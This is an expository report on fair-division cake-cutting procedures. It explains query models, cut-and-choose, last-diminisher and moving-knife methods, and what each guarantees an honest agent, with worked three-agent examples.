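# Cake-cutting by queries: how procedures divide a good from agents' replies, and what they guarantee an honest agent

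## Dividing a cake by asking questions

Cake-cutting is the problem of dividing a single good fairly among people who value its parts differently. The good can be cut anywhere, and its parts are not all alike. It could be a cake with strawberries at one end and chocolate at the other, a tract of land, or the hours on a shared machine. The modern problem comes from a circle of Polish mathematicians in the 1940s. According to Mehra and Psomas (2025), in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting*, one of them, Hugo Steinhaus, posed it while in hiding during the Second World War and described solutions in print in 1948. Cut-and-choose, in which one person cuts the cake in two and the other picks a piece, is far older. Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, trace it to records of land division from more than 2,500 years ago.

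The people sharing a cake, called agents, have different tastes, so weighing the pieces isn't enough to divide it. Their tastes are also private, so whoever runs the division, called the centre, initially knows nothing about them and has to learn about them from the agents. In this report, a procedure is a rule for asking the agents a series of questions and deciding the division from their replies.

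### Valuations and two kinds of fairness

The cake is the interval [0,1]. A piece of cake is any finite collection of disjoint intervals, and a connected piece is a single interval. Each of the n agents has a valuation, a function V that assigns a number to every piece. We assume that no piece has negative value, that the values of disjoint pieces add up, and that the whole cake is worth 1. We also assume that value is divisible, which means that for any fraction, every interval contains a smaller interval worth exactly that fraction of it. It follows that a single point is worth nothing, so it doesn't matter which piece includes the point where a cut is made.

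A valuation is easiest to picture as a density, the value per unit of length at each point. An agent's value for an interval is the area under her density curve over that interval. The examples throughout use three agents. Ann has density 1 everywhere, so a piece is worth its length to her. Bob prefers the left, with density 3/2 on the left half of the cake and 1/2 on the right half. Carol is Bob's mirror image, with density 1/2 on the left half and 3/2 on the right. For each agent, the table gives the points where the value of the cake, measured from the left end, reaches a third, a half and two thirds of the total.

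| Agent | Value of [0,1/2] | Reaches 1/3 at | Reaches 1/2 at | Reaches 2/3 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bob | 3/4 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Carol | 1/4 | 5/9 | 2/3 | 7/9 |

The whole cake is worth 1 to everyone, so these numbers don't measure who is hungrier. Bob's 3/4 for the left half and Ann's 1/2 are not on a common scale. Neither of the main fairness criteria requires one, because both only compare an agent's own values for different pieces.

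A division is proportional if each of the n agents values her own share at 1/n or more. It is envy-free if each agent values her own share at least as highly as anyone else's. With two agents, these conditions are equivalent if the agents receive the whole cake between them, because an agent who values her own share at half or more must value the other share at half or less.

With more than two agents, envy-freeness is stricter than proportionality. Every envy-free division of the whole cake is proportional. Each agent values the n shares at 1 in total and values none of them above her own, so her own share is worth at least 1/n to her.

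The converse fails with three or more agents. Suppose Bob gets the piece [0,2/9], Ann gets [2/9,2/3] and Carol gets [2/3,1]. Bob values his share at 1/3, Ann hers at 4/9 and Carol hers at 1/2, so the division is proportional. But Bob values Ann's share at 1/2, so he envies her. Proportionality guarantees Bob a third but does not restrict how the other two thirds are divided, so one other agent can get most of them. In *Cake Cutting*, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) use the extreme case for their proof, where every agent values her own share at exactly 1/n and her neighbour's at (n−1)/n.

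Work on envy-freeness usually requires a complete division, one that leaves nothing over, because throwing away the whole cake would otherwise count as envy-free. Proportionality already rules this out, since it guarantees each agent a share of the cake's value.

### Two kinds of question

Agents cannot, in general, write down their whole valuations and hand them in, because a density can be almost any curve and no finite list of numbers describes every such curve. Ann could do it with one number, and Bob with three (two densities and the point where they change). Menon and Larson (2017), in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, give this as the reason why most work on the subject relies on questions. For their own impossibility results, they instead consider only valuations with short descriptions, such as densities that are step functions with finitely many steps, and let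 agents reveal them in full. This works for Ann, Bob and Carol, but not for a procedure that has to handle every possible agent.

The standard way of asking is the Robertson–Webb model, after a 1998 book by Jack Robertson and William Webb. Woeginger and Sgall, in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, later gave it a precise form. It has two kinds of question:

- A cut query, cut(i, x, r), asks agent i for a point y such that the interval [x,y] is worth exactly r to her.
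- An evaluation query, eval(i, x, y), asks agent i what the interval [x,y] is worth to her.

So cut(Bob, 0, 1/2) returns 1/3, and eval(Carol, 1/3, 2/3) returns 1/3. A cut query can also have no answer. Bob values everything to the right of 1/2 at only 1/4, so if the centre asks him to mark off a piece worth 1/2 starting there, he replies that none exists. The centre may choose each question based on all earlier replies.

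Allowing only questions about pieces that start at 0 would at most double the number of queries. The value of [x,y] is the value of [0,y] minus the value of [0,x]. A cut query from x for a value r can be replaced by a cut query from 0 for r plus the value of [0,x].

Cut queries are harder to do without. Suppose the centre wants Bob's halfway point and may only use evaluation queries. It can search for it by repeated halving. Bob values [0,1/2] at 3/4, which is too much, [0,1/4] at 3/8, which is too little, and [0,3/8] at 9/16, which is too much. The guesses approach 1/3 but never reach it, because repeated halving only produces fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. Brânzei and Nisan point out that evaluation queries alone may never lead to a fair division, because an agent's entire value may lie in a tiny interval that every question so far has missed. If the centre knows an upper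 bound on the densities, halving finds any mark to within an error of ε, in a number of steps that grows only like log(1/ε).

A procedure is measured by the number of queries it makes in the worst case, and the growth of this number with n is its query complexity. The centre may do any amount of computation between queries without adding to the count. Earlier work often counted only cuts, not evaluations. Woeginger and Sgall counted both in the stricter variant of the model for which they proved their lower bound, and this is now the usual practice.

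A procedure is finite if it always stops, whatever the valuations are, and bounded if it stops within a number of queries that depends only on n, the number of agents. A finite procedure can be unbounded, because even when n is fixed, some valuations may make it exceed any given number of queries.

Counting questions is meaningful only if their form is restricted, because a single real number can carry a great deal of information. Woeginger and Sgall illustrate this with a centre that lets agents cut wherever they like, according to an agreed code. A code can pack n−1 numbers into one (by interleaving their digits, for instance), so each agent could use the position of a single cut to transmit all the points that split the cake into n parts she values equally. The centre would decode these, work out a proportional division and have the agents make the n−1 cuts it needs. Anyone who departed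 from her announced marks would get nothing. This takes only 2n−1 cuts in total, but it defeats the purpose of counting them. Balkanski, Brânzei and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Cake Cutting*, note that an agent could even encode her whole valuation in one number.

Cut and evaluation queries rule this out, because an honest agent asked for her halfway point must reply with that point and cannot use the reply to encode anything else. Balkanski and colleagues apply the same idea by counting a procedure as fair only if its division is fair under every set of valuations that agrees with the replies taken at face value. When Ann replies that [0,1/2] is worth 1/2 to her, the centre learns only the interval's total value, not how that value is spread within it.

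### Where versions of the model differ

Papers that all say "Robertson–Webb" do not always mean the same rules. Two differences matter.

A cut query can have many honest answers when part of the cake is worth nothing to the agent. An agent who wants only the first and last quarters of the cake, and values them equally, can truthfully name any point from 1/4 to 3/4 as her halfway point. Her own guarantee is the same whichever point she names, but another agent's share may depend on it. Suppose she cuts and the other agent, who wants only the middle half, chooses. If she marks 1/4, he can take the piece to the right and get everything he values, but if she marks 1/2, he gets only half of it.

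Woeginger and Sgall, Menon and Larson, and many others require the leftmost honest answer. Robertson and Webb themselves accepted any honest answer, as do Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*. Woeginger and Sgall argue that the choice is harmless for their purposes because one can replace the agent's density with a nearby one that is positive everywhere, which makes the answer unique. As the replacement gets closer to the original, the answers tend to the leftmost point.

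For some tasks, though, leftmost marks are not enough. Cechlárová and Pillárová (2011), in *On the computability of equitable divisions*, add a third kind of request, for the largest point x such that [x,1] has a given value. The agent in the example would answer 3/4 if asked for half. A request for slightly more than half of the cake, counted from the left, yields a mark slightly to the right of 3/4, and a smaller excess yields a closer mark, but no finite number of such replies establishes where the worthless stretch ends. For the same reason, a procedure cannot guarantee that no agent receives cake that is worthless to them but valuable to someone else.

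The other difference is whether the centre may use points that no agent has marked. In Woeginger and Sgall's version it may not. Evaluation queries concern only cuts that some agent has already made, and every share must begin and end at such a cut or at an end of the cake. Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026), in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake*, restate the model in this form and defend the restrictions as severe but necessary. The permissive version, which some papers call RW⁺, lets the centre ask about any interval and make the final cuts anywhere. Ann's halfway point is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. If the centre cut at 5/12, midway between them, Bob would get [0,5/12], worth 5/8 to him, and Ann would get the rest, worth 7/12 to her, so both would have more than half. The centre can make this cut in the permissive version, but in the strict version it must first get an agent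 to mark a point between 1/3 and 1/2.

A procedure that obeys the strict rules also works under the permissive ones. An impossibility result, such as a proof that a task needs many questions, is stronger if it also holds under the permissive rules, where the centre may ask about any point. Mackenzie and Suzuki give a five-agent procedure that obeys the strict rules and a lower bound for seven or more agents that holds under the permissive ones. The choice of rules often makes little difference to the number of questions needed, but it affects what researchers know about truthful procedures, in which no agent can ever gain by lying. Brânzei and Nisan report a full description of these procedures for two agents under the strict rules but not under the permissive ones.

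### Cut-and-choose in two queries

The old method for two people fits the model exactly. Let Ann cut and Bob choose, and suppose that both answer honestly.

The centre first asks cut(Ann, 0, 1/2), and Ann marks 1/2. It then asks eval(Bob, 0, 1/2), and Bob answers 3/4. It doesn't need to ask him about the right half, which must be worth 1/4 to him because his values add up to 1. Since 3/4 is more than half, Bob gets [0,1/2] and Ann gets [1/2,1], which she values at 1/2. If Bob had answered less than 1/2, Ann would have got [0,1/2] and Bob [1/2,1].

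The division is envy-free, and would be for any valuations. Ann cut the cake into two pieces she values equally, so she does not envy Bob whichever piece he takes. Bob got the piece he values more, so he does not envy her. The procedure is also bounded, because it takes only two queries for any two agents.

It does treat them differently. An honest cutter always ends up with exactly 1/2, and any surplus from their different tastes goes to the chooser. Swap the roles and Bob marks his own halfway point, 1/3. Ann values [0,1/3] at 1/3, so she takes the right-hand piece, worth 2/3 to her, and Bob keeps [0,1/3], worth exactly 1/2 to him. Both would rather choose than cut. (A cutter who knew the chooser's tastes could claw back some of the surplus by marking a false midpoint.)

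### Reporting all at once

In cut-and-choose, the centre needs Ann's reply before it can put its question to Bob. Balkanski and colleagues studied procedures without this back-and-forth, in which all agents simultaneously report a few marks and the values of the intervals between them, and the centre divides the cake from those reports alone. For two agents, each needs to report only a halfway point. The agent whose mark lies further left gets everything up to it, and the other gets the rest. Ann's mark is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, so Bob gets [0,1/3] and Ann gets [1/3,1], the same division as when Bob cuts and Ann chooses.

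With n agents, each reports the marks that split the cake into n intervals of equal value to her. The centre finds the earliest first mark and gives its owner the cake up to that point. It then finds the earliest second mark among the remaining agents, gives its owner the cake from the last cut to that mark, and continues in the same way. In the example with three agents, Bob has the earliest first mark, at 2/9, so he gets [0,2/9]. Ann's second mark, at 2/3, comes before Carol's at 7/9, so Ann gets [2/9,2/3] and Carol gets the rest. This is the division from earlier in which Bob envies Ann.

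The result is always proportional. An agent who gets her share in round t did not have the earliest mark in round t−1, so her mark t−1 is at or after the start of her share. Her share ends at her mark t, so it contains the whole interval between these two marks, which she values at 1/n.

Shorter reports are not enough. Suppose one agent reports only n−1 intervals, and each of the other n−1 agents wants a different one of them and nothing else. Each of those agents must get some part of the interval he wants. The first agent's report does not rule out that all her value for that interval lies in the part he gets, so her share may be worth nothing to her. The measure here is the length of the longest single report, so it is not comparable with a count of queries. Eliciting all these marks one at a time would take on the order of n² cut queries.

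No single-round procedure can guarantee exact envy-freeness among three or more agents, however many marks they may send. Balkanski and colleagues take one agent with Ann's uniform valuation and, for any finite report she might make, construct valuations for the others such that every division either leaves someone envious outright or cuts through one of the intervals she reported. Her report gives only the total value of that interval, so all of that value might lie on the wrong side of the cut, in which case she envies someone. If the agents accept envy of up to some ε > 0, reports whose length grows in proportion to n/ε² are enough.

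## The last-diminisher procedure

Cut-and-choose has no obvious counterpart for three people, and Steinhaus set out to find one. According to MacTutor's biography *Hugo Dyonizy Steinhaus*, he posed the general problem in 1944. He could solve it for three people, using what mathematicians now call the lone-divider method.

Suppose Ann is the divider. She cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally, and Bob and Carol each name the pieces they would accept as a third. With the valuations from the running example, Ann cuts at 1/3 and 2/3. Bob accepts the left and middle pieces, worth 1/2 and 1/3 to him, and Carol accepts the middle and right ones. Bob can then have the left piece, Carol the right and Ann the middle. If Bob and Carol each accept only one piece, and it is the same piece, both value each of the other two at less than a third. Ann takes one of those two. Bob and Carol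 recombine the remaining pieces, which each of them values at more than two thirds of the cake, and share the result by cut-and-choose.

This does not extend easily to four people. Harold Kuhn of Princeton generalised it in 1967, according to Macmillan's *Cake-Division Procedures*, a textbook chapter. Long before that, Steinhaus had passed the problem to Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, who solved it for any number of people with a different idea. They were established colleagues of his by then, though Macmillan calls them his students. Banach had been writing papers with Steinhaus since 1916, and in the 1930s Knaster edited a series of monographs with both of them.

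Knaster published a note on "Steinhaus's problem" in 1946, and *Optimal partitioning of a measurable space* lists it in its bibliography. Steinhaus's own paper, "The problem of fair division", appeared in *Econometrica* in 1948. According to Science News Explores' *Cake-cutting math offers lessons that go far beyond dessert plates*, Steinhaus described his method for three people in that paper and discussed his colleagues' method for any number, which is the last-diminisher procedure.

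### Passing a slice round

The first agent cuts a slice of any size from the cake. Each of the other agents in turn may trim the slice, returning the trimmings to the cake, or pass it on unchanged. After everyone has had a turn, the last agent to cut or trim the slice must take it and leave. The others repeat the procedure with what remains. When only two agents are left, they use cut-and-choose.

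The procedure's fairness comes from a strategy that any agent can follow but that the rules don't require. If she cuts first, she cuts a slice worth exactly 1/n of the original cake to her. If she receives a slice she values at more than 1/n, she trims it to exactly 1/n, and otherwise she passes it on unchanged.

Suppose Ann cuts the slice [0,1/3], then Bob and Carol inspect it in turn. Bob values it at 1/2, so he trims it to [0,2/9]. Carol values the trimmed slice at 1/9 and passes, so Bob takes it. If Carol had started, she would have cut [0,5/9], Ann would have trimmed it to [0,1/3], and Bob would have trimmed it to [0,2/9]. Bob would have received the same slice, but after three cuts instead of two.

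The procedure needs the rule that the last agent to trim a slice must take it. Otherwise, Bob could trim any slice Ann was about to receive and then decline it, leaving her with less without losing anything himself.

The strategy requires an agent to recognise a slice worth 1/n of the whole. This is more than cut-and-choose requires, since the cutter and the chooser need only a preference between pieces, as Robertson and Webb (1997) point out in *Extensions of Cut-and-Choose Fair Division*.

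Cut-and-choose is not simply the two-person case of the last-diminisher procedure, as Parikh (2003) remarks in *The Logic of Games and its Applications*. With only Ann and Bob, the last-diminisher procedure would have Ann cut [0,1/2], and Bob would trim it to [0,1/3] and take it. Ann would get [1/3,1], worth 2/3 to her. Under cut-and-choose with Ann cutting, Bob takes all of [0,1/2], which is worth 3/4 to him instead of the 1/2 he gets by trimming, and Ann gets exactly half by her own valuation.

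### The same procedure in queries

Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026), in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, describe a version in which the centre does the work of passing the slice round. Let x be the left end of the cake that remains, so that x = 0 at the start. Each round has three steps:

1. The centre asks every remaining agent i the question cut(i, x, 1/n), so each marks the point where a slice starting at x reaches a value of 1/n to her.
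2. The agent with the smallest mark, y, gets [x,y] and leaves. If there is a tie, either agent will do.
3. The point y becomes the new x.

When only one agent is left, she gets the rest of the cake. The smallest mark is where the slice would have ended if everyone had trimmed it honestly, whatever the order. (Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier replaced the marks with a moving knife in 1961.)

In the first round of the running example, Bob marks 2/9, Ann 1/3 and Carol 5/9, so Bob takes [0,2/9]. The centre then asks Ann and Carol each to mark the end of a slice that starts at 2/9 and is worth 1/3 to them. Ann's density is 1, so she marks 2/9 + 1/3 = 5/9. Carol values the stretch from 2/9 to 1/2 at 5/36 and needs another 7/36. At density 3/2, she needs a further 7/54 of the cake, so she marks 17/27, to the right of Ann's mark. Ann takes [2/9,5/9] and Carol gets [5/9,1]. The table shows how each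 agent values the three shares.

| Agent | Bob's share [0,2/9] | Ann's share [2/9,5/9] | Carol's share [5/9,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Ann | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Carol | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |

### Why an honest agent gets her share

Whenever an honest agent is still in the procedure and k agents remain, she values the remaining cake at k/n or more, whatever the other agents do. Arndt and colleagues call this the abundance condition when it holds for every remaining agent.

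At the start k = n and the whole cake is worth 1 to her, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at the beginning of some round with at least two agents left. The remaining cake is worth at least 1/n to her, so she can mark a slice of that value. There are two cases:

- Her mark is the smallest and she wins the slice. It is worth exactly 1/n to her, and she leaves with a fair share.
- Someone else wins the slice. It ends at or before her own mark, so it is worth at most 1/n to her. What remains is worth at least k/n − 1/n = (k−1)/n, and k−1 agents remain, so the claim holds for the next round too.

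Either she wins a slice at some point, or she is the last one left. If she is last, k = 1, and by the claim the remainder is worth at least 1/n to her.

The proof uses only the honest agent's own valuation and marks. It also works for the physical version, where slices can have any shape. If someone else takes a slice, she either trimmed it to 1/n herself or valued it at no more than that, and later trimming cannot have raised its value to her.

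### What the others can do to her

An agent can trim too much. Suppose Bob marks 1/9 in the first round when his honest mark is 2/9. He wins [0,1/9], which is worth only 1/6 to him, and leaves more cake for the others. Ann marks 4/9 and still gets exactly a third by her own valuation, while Carol's share grows to [4/9,1], worth 7/9 to her.

An agent can also refuse to trim any slice. If Bob passes every slice, Ann wins [0,1/3] and Carol then wins [1/3,2/3], each worth a third to its owner. Bob is left with [2/3,1], worth 1/6 to him. He valued the first slice at 1/2, so once Ann took it, he and Carol had to share a remainder worth only 1/2 to him. The guarantee covers an agent only if she answers honestly in every round until she leaves.

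A large first cut does not harm an honest agent, because she trims it when it reaches her and nobody may make the slice bigger again. If an agent refuses to answer a cut query, or names a point outside the remaining cake, the centre can treat the reply as a mark at the far right, which amounts to passing. An honest agent can always give a mark, so the round still produces a slice. Query procedures in general protect honest agents in the same way, by replacing an impossible reply with a harmless one.

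The others can also act together. Woeginger and Sgall's definition of a fair procedure requires that an agent be able to secure her share even if the other n−1 all plot against her. The proof for the last-diminisher procedure already covers this case, because it holds for every sequence of marks the others might make, whether they choose them separately or together. Parikh uses the same idea in a logic of games with many players, where he treats all the others as a single opponent to work out what one player can be sure of achieving.

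Colluding agents can still take everything above an honest agent's guarantee. Suppose Ann and Bob know Carol's valuation exactly and collude against her. In the first round, Bob marks a point just to the left of Carol's mark and takes almost all of [0,5/9]. Carol's next mark is close to 7/9, and Ann marks just to the left of it. Carol is left with [7/9,1], which is worth 1/3 to her, instead of the 2/3 she got when all three played honestly. Ann and Bob now hold [0,7/9] between them and can divide it again in private. If they cut it at 7/18, Bob gets a piece worth 7/12 to him and Ann gets one worth 7/18 to her. Each gets more than the 1/3 that honest play would have given them.

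### Who gets the surplus

Each agent who wins a slice gets exactly 1/n by her own valuation, because she marked the slice herself. Any surplus goes to the agent who is left at the end. The three shares in the example are worth 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 to their owners, for a total of 4/3. If all three had had Ann's tastes, the total would have been 1, with no surplus. Discover's *Dividing the Spoils* reports that Alan Taylor, a mathematician who works on fair division, credits Steinhaus with first observing that differences in taste make the problem easier.

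The surplus depends on the direction of the division. If the valuations stay the same but the centre starts from the right end, Carol's mark comes first, at 7/9, and she takes [7/9,1]. Ann then takes [4/9,7/9], and Bob gets [0,4/9], worth 2/3 to him. Bob and Carol have swapped places in the order.

The abundance condition also allows the centre to ask different questions after the first round. It can have the agents mark 1/n of the original cake, measured from the last cut, as above. It can treat the remainder as a new cake and ask each of the k agents left for 1/k of its value to her. Or it can keep measuring from 0 and ask for 2/n of the original cake in the second round, 3/n in the third, and so on, which is the rule the centre used to turn simultaneous reports into a proportional division. Bob gets [0,2/9] in every case, but what the other two agents get depends on the rule.

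| What Ann and Carol mark in the second round | Ann's share | Its value to Ann | Carol's share | Its value to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original cake, from the last cut | [2/9,5/9] | 1/3 | [5/9,1] | 2/3 |
| Half of what is left | [2/9,11/18] | 7/18 | [11/18,1] | 7/12 |
| Two thirds of the original cake, from 0 | [2/9,2/3] | 4/9 | [2/3,1] | 1/2 |

All three versions preserve the abundance condition. If an honest agent values the remainder at R, which is at least k/n, and someone else takes a slice worth at most R/k to her, she values what is left at (k−1)R/k or more, which is at least (k−1)/n. If the marks run from 0, the argument is the same as for simultaneous reports. Steinhaus's original procedure ends with cut-and-choose between the last two agents. If Ann cuts, this gives the same result as asking for half of what is left.

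### Envy

The query version produces a proportional division in which Carol envies no one, but Bob envies Ann and Ann envies Carol. Bob values his own share at 1/3 and Ann's at 4/9, while Ann values her own share at 1/3 and Carol's at 4/9.

Macmillan traces the problem to the rule that the winner of a slice leaves. Bob had left by the time Ann marked her slice, so he could not trim it. The proof shows that he is protected against slices taken before his own, but he has no say in how the others divide the rest.

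So in this version an honest agent never envies anyone who left before her, because she valued each of their slices at 1/n or less and her own share is worth at least 1/n to her. She can envy only agents who left later, so the last agent, if honest, envies nobody. This no longer holds if the marks run from 0, because a slice can then begin far to the left of an agent's previous mark, and she may value it at well over 1/n when someone else wins it.

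Envy was avoidable with these tastes, since the lone-divider method, with Ann dividing, cut the same cake at 1/3 and 2/3 and left nobody envious. But that method can also cause envy. When Bob and Carol both want the same piece, they use cut-and-choose to share what Ann values as two thirds of the cake. If Ann thinks they split it unevenly, she envies whoever got the larger part.

### Questions, cuts and connected pieces

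The centre asks n questions in the first round, n−1 in the second, and so on down to 2, when two agents remain. The total is (n² + n − 2)/2, which is 5 questions for three agents, 54 for ten and 5,049 for a hundred. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of questions. The total is high because the centre questions every remaining agent to settle a single share. Shimon Even and Azaria Paz reduced the number to the order of n log n in 1984 by splitting the agents into two groups in each round.

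In the physical version, every trim is a real cut, and the trimmings go back on the cake. Science News Explores mentions this as a practical flaw, because if many people trim, the later rounds may be dividing crumbs. Agents can avoid the problem by marking the cake instead of cutting it. The centre then makes one cut per round, n−1 in all, which is the fewest that can produce n pieces.

Every share in the query version is a connected piece, and the shares lie from left to right in the order in which the agents departed. Connected pieces matter more when the good is land or time on a shared machine than when it is cake, because a single plot may be far more useful than several scattered strips, and each agent may need one unbroken session on the machine. The procedure divides the whole cake. It needs only cut queries and cuts only at points that some agent has marked, so it obeys the strict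 version of the Robertson–Webb rules.

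## Moving-knife procedures

In each round of the last-diminisher procedure, the centre collects a mark from every remaining agent and uses only the leftmost one. Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier's procedure of 1961 finds that mark without collecting the others. A referee moves a knife slowly across the cake until an agent who wants the slice calls out and stops it. In later procedures, the agents hold knives themselves. *How to Cut a Cake Fairly* (Stromquist 1980) uses a sword and three knives to divide a cake among three people without envy, in connected pieces. A. K. Austin's procedure of 1982 uses two knives to find a piece that two people both value at exactly half. No finite number of cut and evaluation queries can achieve either result exactly.

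### One knife

The referee moves the knife steadily from the left end of the cake toward the right. The first agent to call "cut" takes the slice to the left of the knife and leaves. The referee continues from the cut with the remaining agents, and the last agent gets the rest. An honest agent calls as soon as the slice is worth 1/n of the whole cake to her. Stromquist quotes a version for three people from a 1978 book by the puzzle writer Martin Gardner. In that version the cake can have any shape, as long as the amount on one side of the knife grows continuously from nothing to everything.

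With Ann, Bob and Carol, Bob stops the knife at 2/9 and Ann stops it at 5/9, which leaves [5/9,1] for Carol. The agents get the same shares as in the query version but reveal less. When Bob stops the knife, the others learn where his mark is, but he learns only that theirs are further right.

The proof for the last-diminisher procedure also holds for an honest agent here, because any slice that someone else wins by calling before her, or at the same instant, is worth at most 1/n to her, whatever the reason for the call. If Bob calls late, Ann still gets her third, while Bob may get more than a third, because Ann won't stop the knife until the slice is worth 1/3 to her, or may lose the slice to her.

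All this assumes that agents react instantly. Ian Stewart, writing on the mathematics website WhyDoMath, is uneasy about moving knives because people take time to react, and he suggests moving the knife very slowly. If the knife moves at speed s, an agent's density never exceeds D, and she reacts a time t too late, then a rival can take a slice worth at most 1/n + Dst to her, so halving the speed halves the bound on the excess over 1/n.

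### Two knives

Cut-and-choose gives the cutter exactly half and leaves any surplus to the chooser. Austin's procedure treats the two agents alike, because it finds a piece that both value at exactly half. Brânzei and Nisan describe it in three steps:

1. A referee moves a knife from the left end of the cake until one of the agents calls stop.
2. The caller places a second knife at the left end and moves both knives to the right.
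3. When the other agent calls stop, a random draw gives one agent the piece between the knives and the other agent the two outer pieces.

An honest agent calls when the cake to the left of the knife is worth half to her. If she calls first, she then moves two knives so that the piece between them is always worth half to her. If the other agent calls first, he moves the knives, and she stops him when the piece between them is worth half to her.

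Suppose Bob calls first, at 1/3. He starts with the knives at 0 and 1/3 and moves them at equal speed until the right knife reaches 1/2. Beyond that point cake is worth a third as much to him, so the right knife has to move three times as fast as the left one. Ann values the piece between the knives at 1/3 when he starts, and would value it at 2/3 if he continued until it was [1/3,1]. She stops him when the knives are at 1/4 and 3/4. Both agents value [1/4,3/4] at exactly 1/2, and so also value the two outer pieces together at 1/2.

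Let z be the point of the first call. To protect an agent against a false caller, the rules must require that the knives move continuously and that the left knife be at z when the right knife reaches the right end of the cake. Suppose the other agent called first and Ann is honest. She had not called by z, so she values [0,z] at half or less and [z,1] at half or more. The piece between the knives starts as [0,z] and ends as [z,1], and its value to her changes continuously, so at some moment it is worth exactly half. She calls then, and she gets half whichever piece the draw gives her. This holds even if the other agent ignores his own valuation both when he calls and when he moves the knives.

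An honest caller is just as safe, because every position of her knives splits the cake into two pieces she values equally. She gets half by her own valuation no matter when, or whether, the other agent stops her.

If the other agent makes the knives jump, so that the piece's value to Ann goes from 0.4 to 0.6, it is never worth exactly a half to her, which is what she is waiting for. The draw still gives her a half on average, because the piece and the rest of the cake are together worth 1 to her, but she may end up with 0.4. The draw also keeps the second agent honest, because if he could pick his piece, he would wait until the two pieces were most unequal instead of equal.

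Austin's procedure doesn't take advantage of the agents' differences in taste, because both end up with exactly half and neither gets the chooser's surplus. It is mainly used inside other procedures, such as the envy-free procedure for four agents by Steven Brams, Alan Taylor and William Zwicker, which runs it twice.

An extension produces k pieces that two agents both value at exactly 1/k. One agent cuts the cake into k intervals that she values equally. Unless the other agent also values them all equally, there are two neighbouring intervals, one of which he values at 1/k or less and the other at 1/k or more. She slides a pair of knives from one to the other, always keeping a piece she values at 1/k between them, and he stops her when he also values that piece at 1/k. They set it aside and repeat the process with the rest.

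To divide the cake into thirds, Ann cuts at 1/3 and 2/3. Bob happens to value the middle piece at exactly 1/3, so they set it aside. They push the two remaining pieces together, and Bob values the left one at 1/2 and the right one at 1/6. Ann slides her knives from the left piece to the right until Bob stops her at [1/6,1/3] plus [2/3,5/6], which he values at 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The remainder is also worth 1/3 to each of them.

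### A sword and three knives

In Dubins and Spanier's procedure, the agent who takes the first slice may prefer another agent's slice once the others have divided the rest. Stromquist's procedure for three agents makes both cuts at the same moment, so an agent knows all three pieces before she calls.

A referee moves a sword over the cake from left to right. Each of three agents holds a knife over the part to the right of the sword, and an honest agent keeps her knife at the point that halves the value of that part for her as the sword advances. When someone calls "cut", the referee cuts at the sword and at the middle knife. The caller gets the left piece. Of the other two agents, the one whose knife is nearer the sword gets the centre piece, and the other gets the right piece.

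An honest agent calls when the left piece becomes worth as much to her as the better of the other two. In the running example, Ann's knife is the middle one of the three. When the sword is at x, her knife is at (1+x)/2, and Bob values the left piece at 3x/2 and the centre piece at 3/4 − 5x/4. These values are equal at x = 3/11. Neither Ann nor Carol has reason to call before then, so Bob calls, and the cuts are made at 3/11 and 7/11. The table gives each agent's values in units of 1/22 of the cake's value.

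| Agent | Left [0,3/11] | Centre [3/11,7/11] | Right [7/11,1] | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 9 | 9 | 4 | Left |
| Ann | 6 | 8 | 8 | Centre |
| Carol | 3 | 7 | 12 | Right |

Nobody envies anybody, and each agent gets a connected piece.

An honest agent never envies anyone. If she makes the call, she gets the left piece, which is worth exactly as much to her as the better of the other two. If someone else calls, the left piece is worth no more to her than the better of the other two, since she has been silent, and she gets that better piece. If her knife is to the left of the middle one, she gets the centre piece, which she values at more than half of what lies beyond the sword. If her knife is to the right of the middle one, she gets the right piece, which she also values at more than half. If her knife is the middle one, the two pieces are worth the same to her.

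This argument holds even if the other agents lie. A liar can call too soon, refuse to call, or hold his knife far from his true midpoint, and two liars can do so together. This can change where the middle knife is, but the honest agent compares the pieces that the referee would cut. If two agents call at once, Stromquist lets the referee favour either of them. An honest agent who loses such a tie gets whichever of the other two pieces she prefers, which at that moment is worth as much to her as the left one.

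Stromquist writes that the procedure does not extend to more than three agents. For any number n of agents, he proves that n−1 parallel cuts can give every agent a piece she likes at least as well as any other, provided that agents' values change continuously as the cuts move and nobody prefers an empty piece. The proof does not show how to find the cuts.

### When a knife jumps

The tie rule is harmless only if the knives move continuously. Suppose Ann is honest and the sword is at 0.4. Her own knife is at 0.7, Bob's is at 0.8 and Carol's is at 0.9, so the second cut would fall at Bob's knife. Ann values the three pieces at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and she calls. At the same instant, Bob moves his knife abruptly to 0.6 and calls too. Ann's knife is now in the middle, and the pieces are worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to her.

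If the referee favours Ann, she gets the left piece and envies no one. If the referee favours Bob, he gets the left piece, which Ann values at 0.4, and she gets the centre piece, which she values at 0.3. She then envies Bob and values her own share at less than a third of the cake, so the guarantee fails for both envy-freeness and proportionality. Bob gains nothing from the jump, because he could have called for the left piece anyway. But Carol's share grows from [0.8,1] to [0.7,1], so the two can benefit jointly if they collude.

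Bob doesn't need a tie. With the sword at 0.39, Ann values the left and centre pieces at 0.39 and 0.41 and has no reason to call. If Bob jumps and calls in one movement, she gets 0.305. If he jumps without calling immediately, he gains nothing, because Ann can call at once and take the left piece.

Continuous motion prevents this. Bob can't move his knife from 0.8 to below 0.7 without passing through every point between. As he moves it, the centre piece's value to Ann falls gradually from 0.41. She calls when it reaches 0.39, the same as the left piece, and at that moment she doesn't mind who wins a tie.

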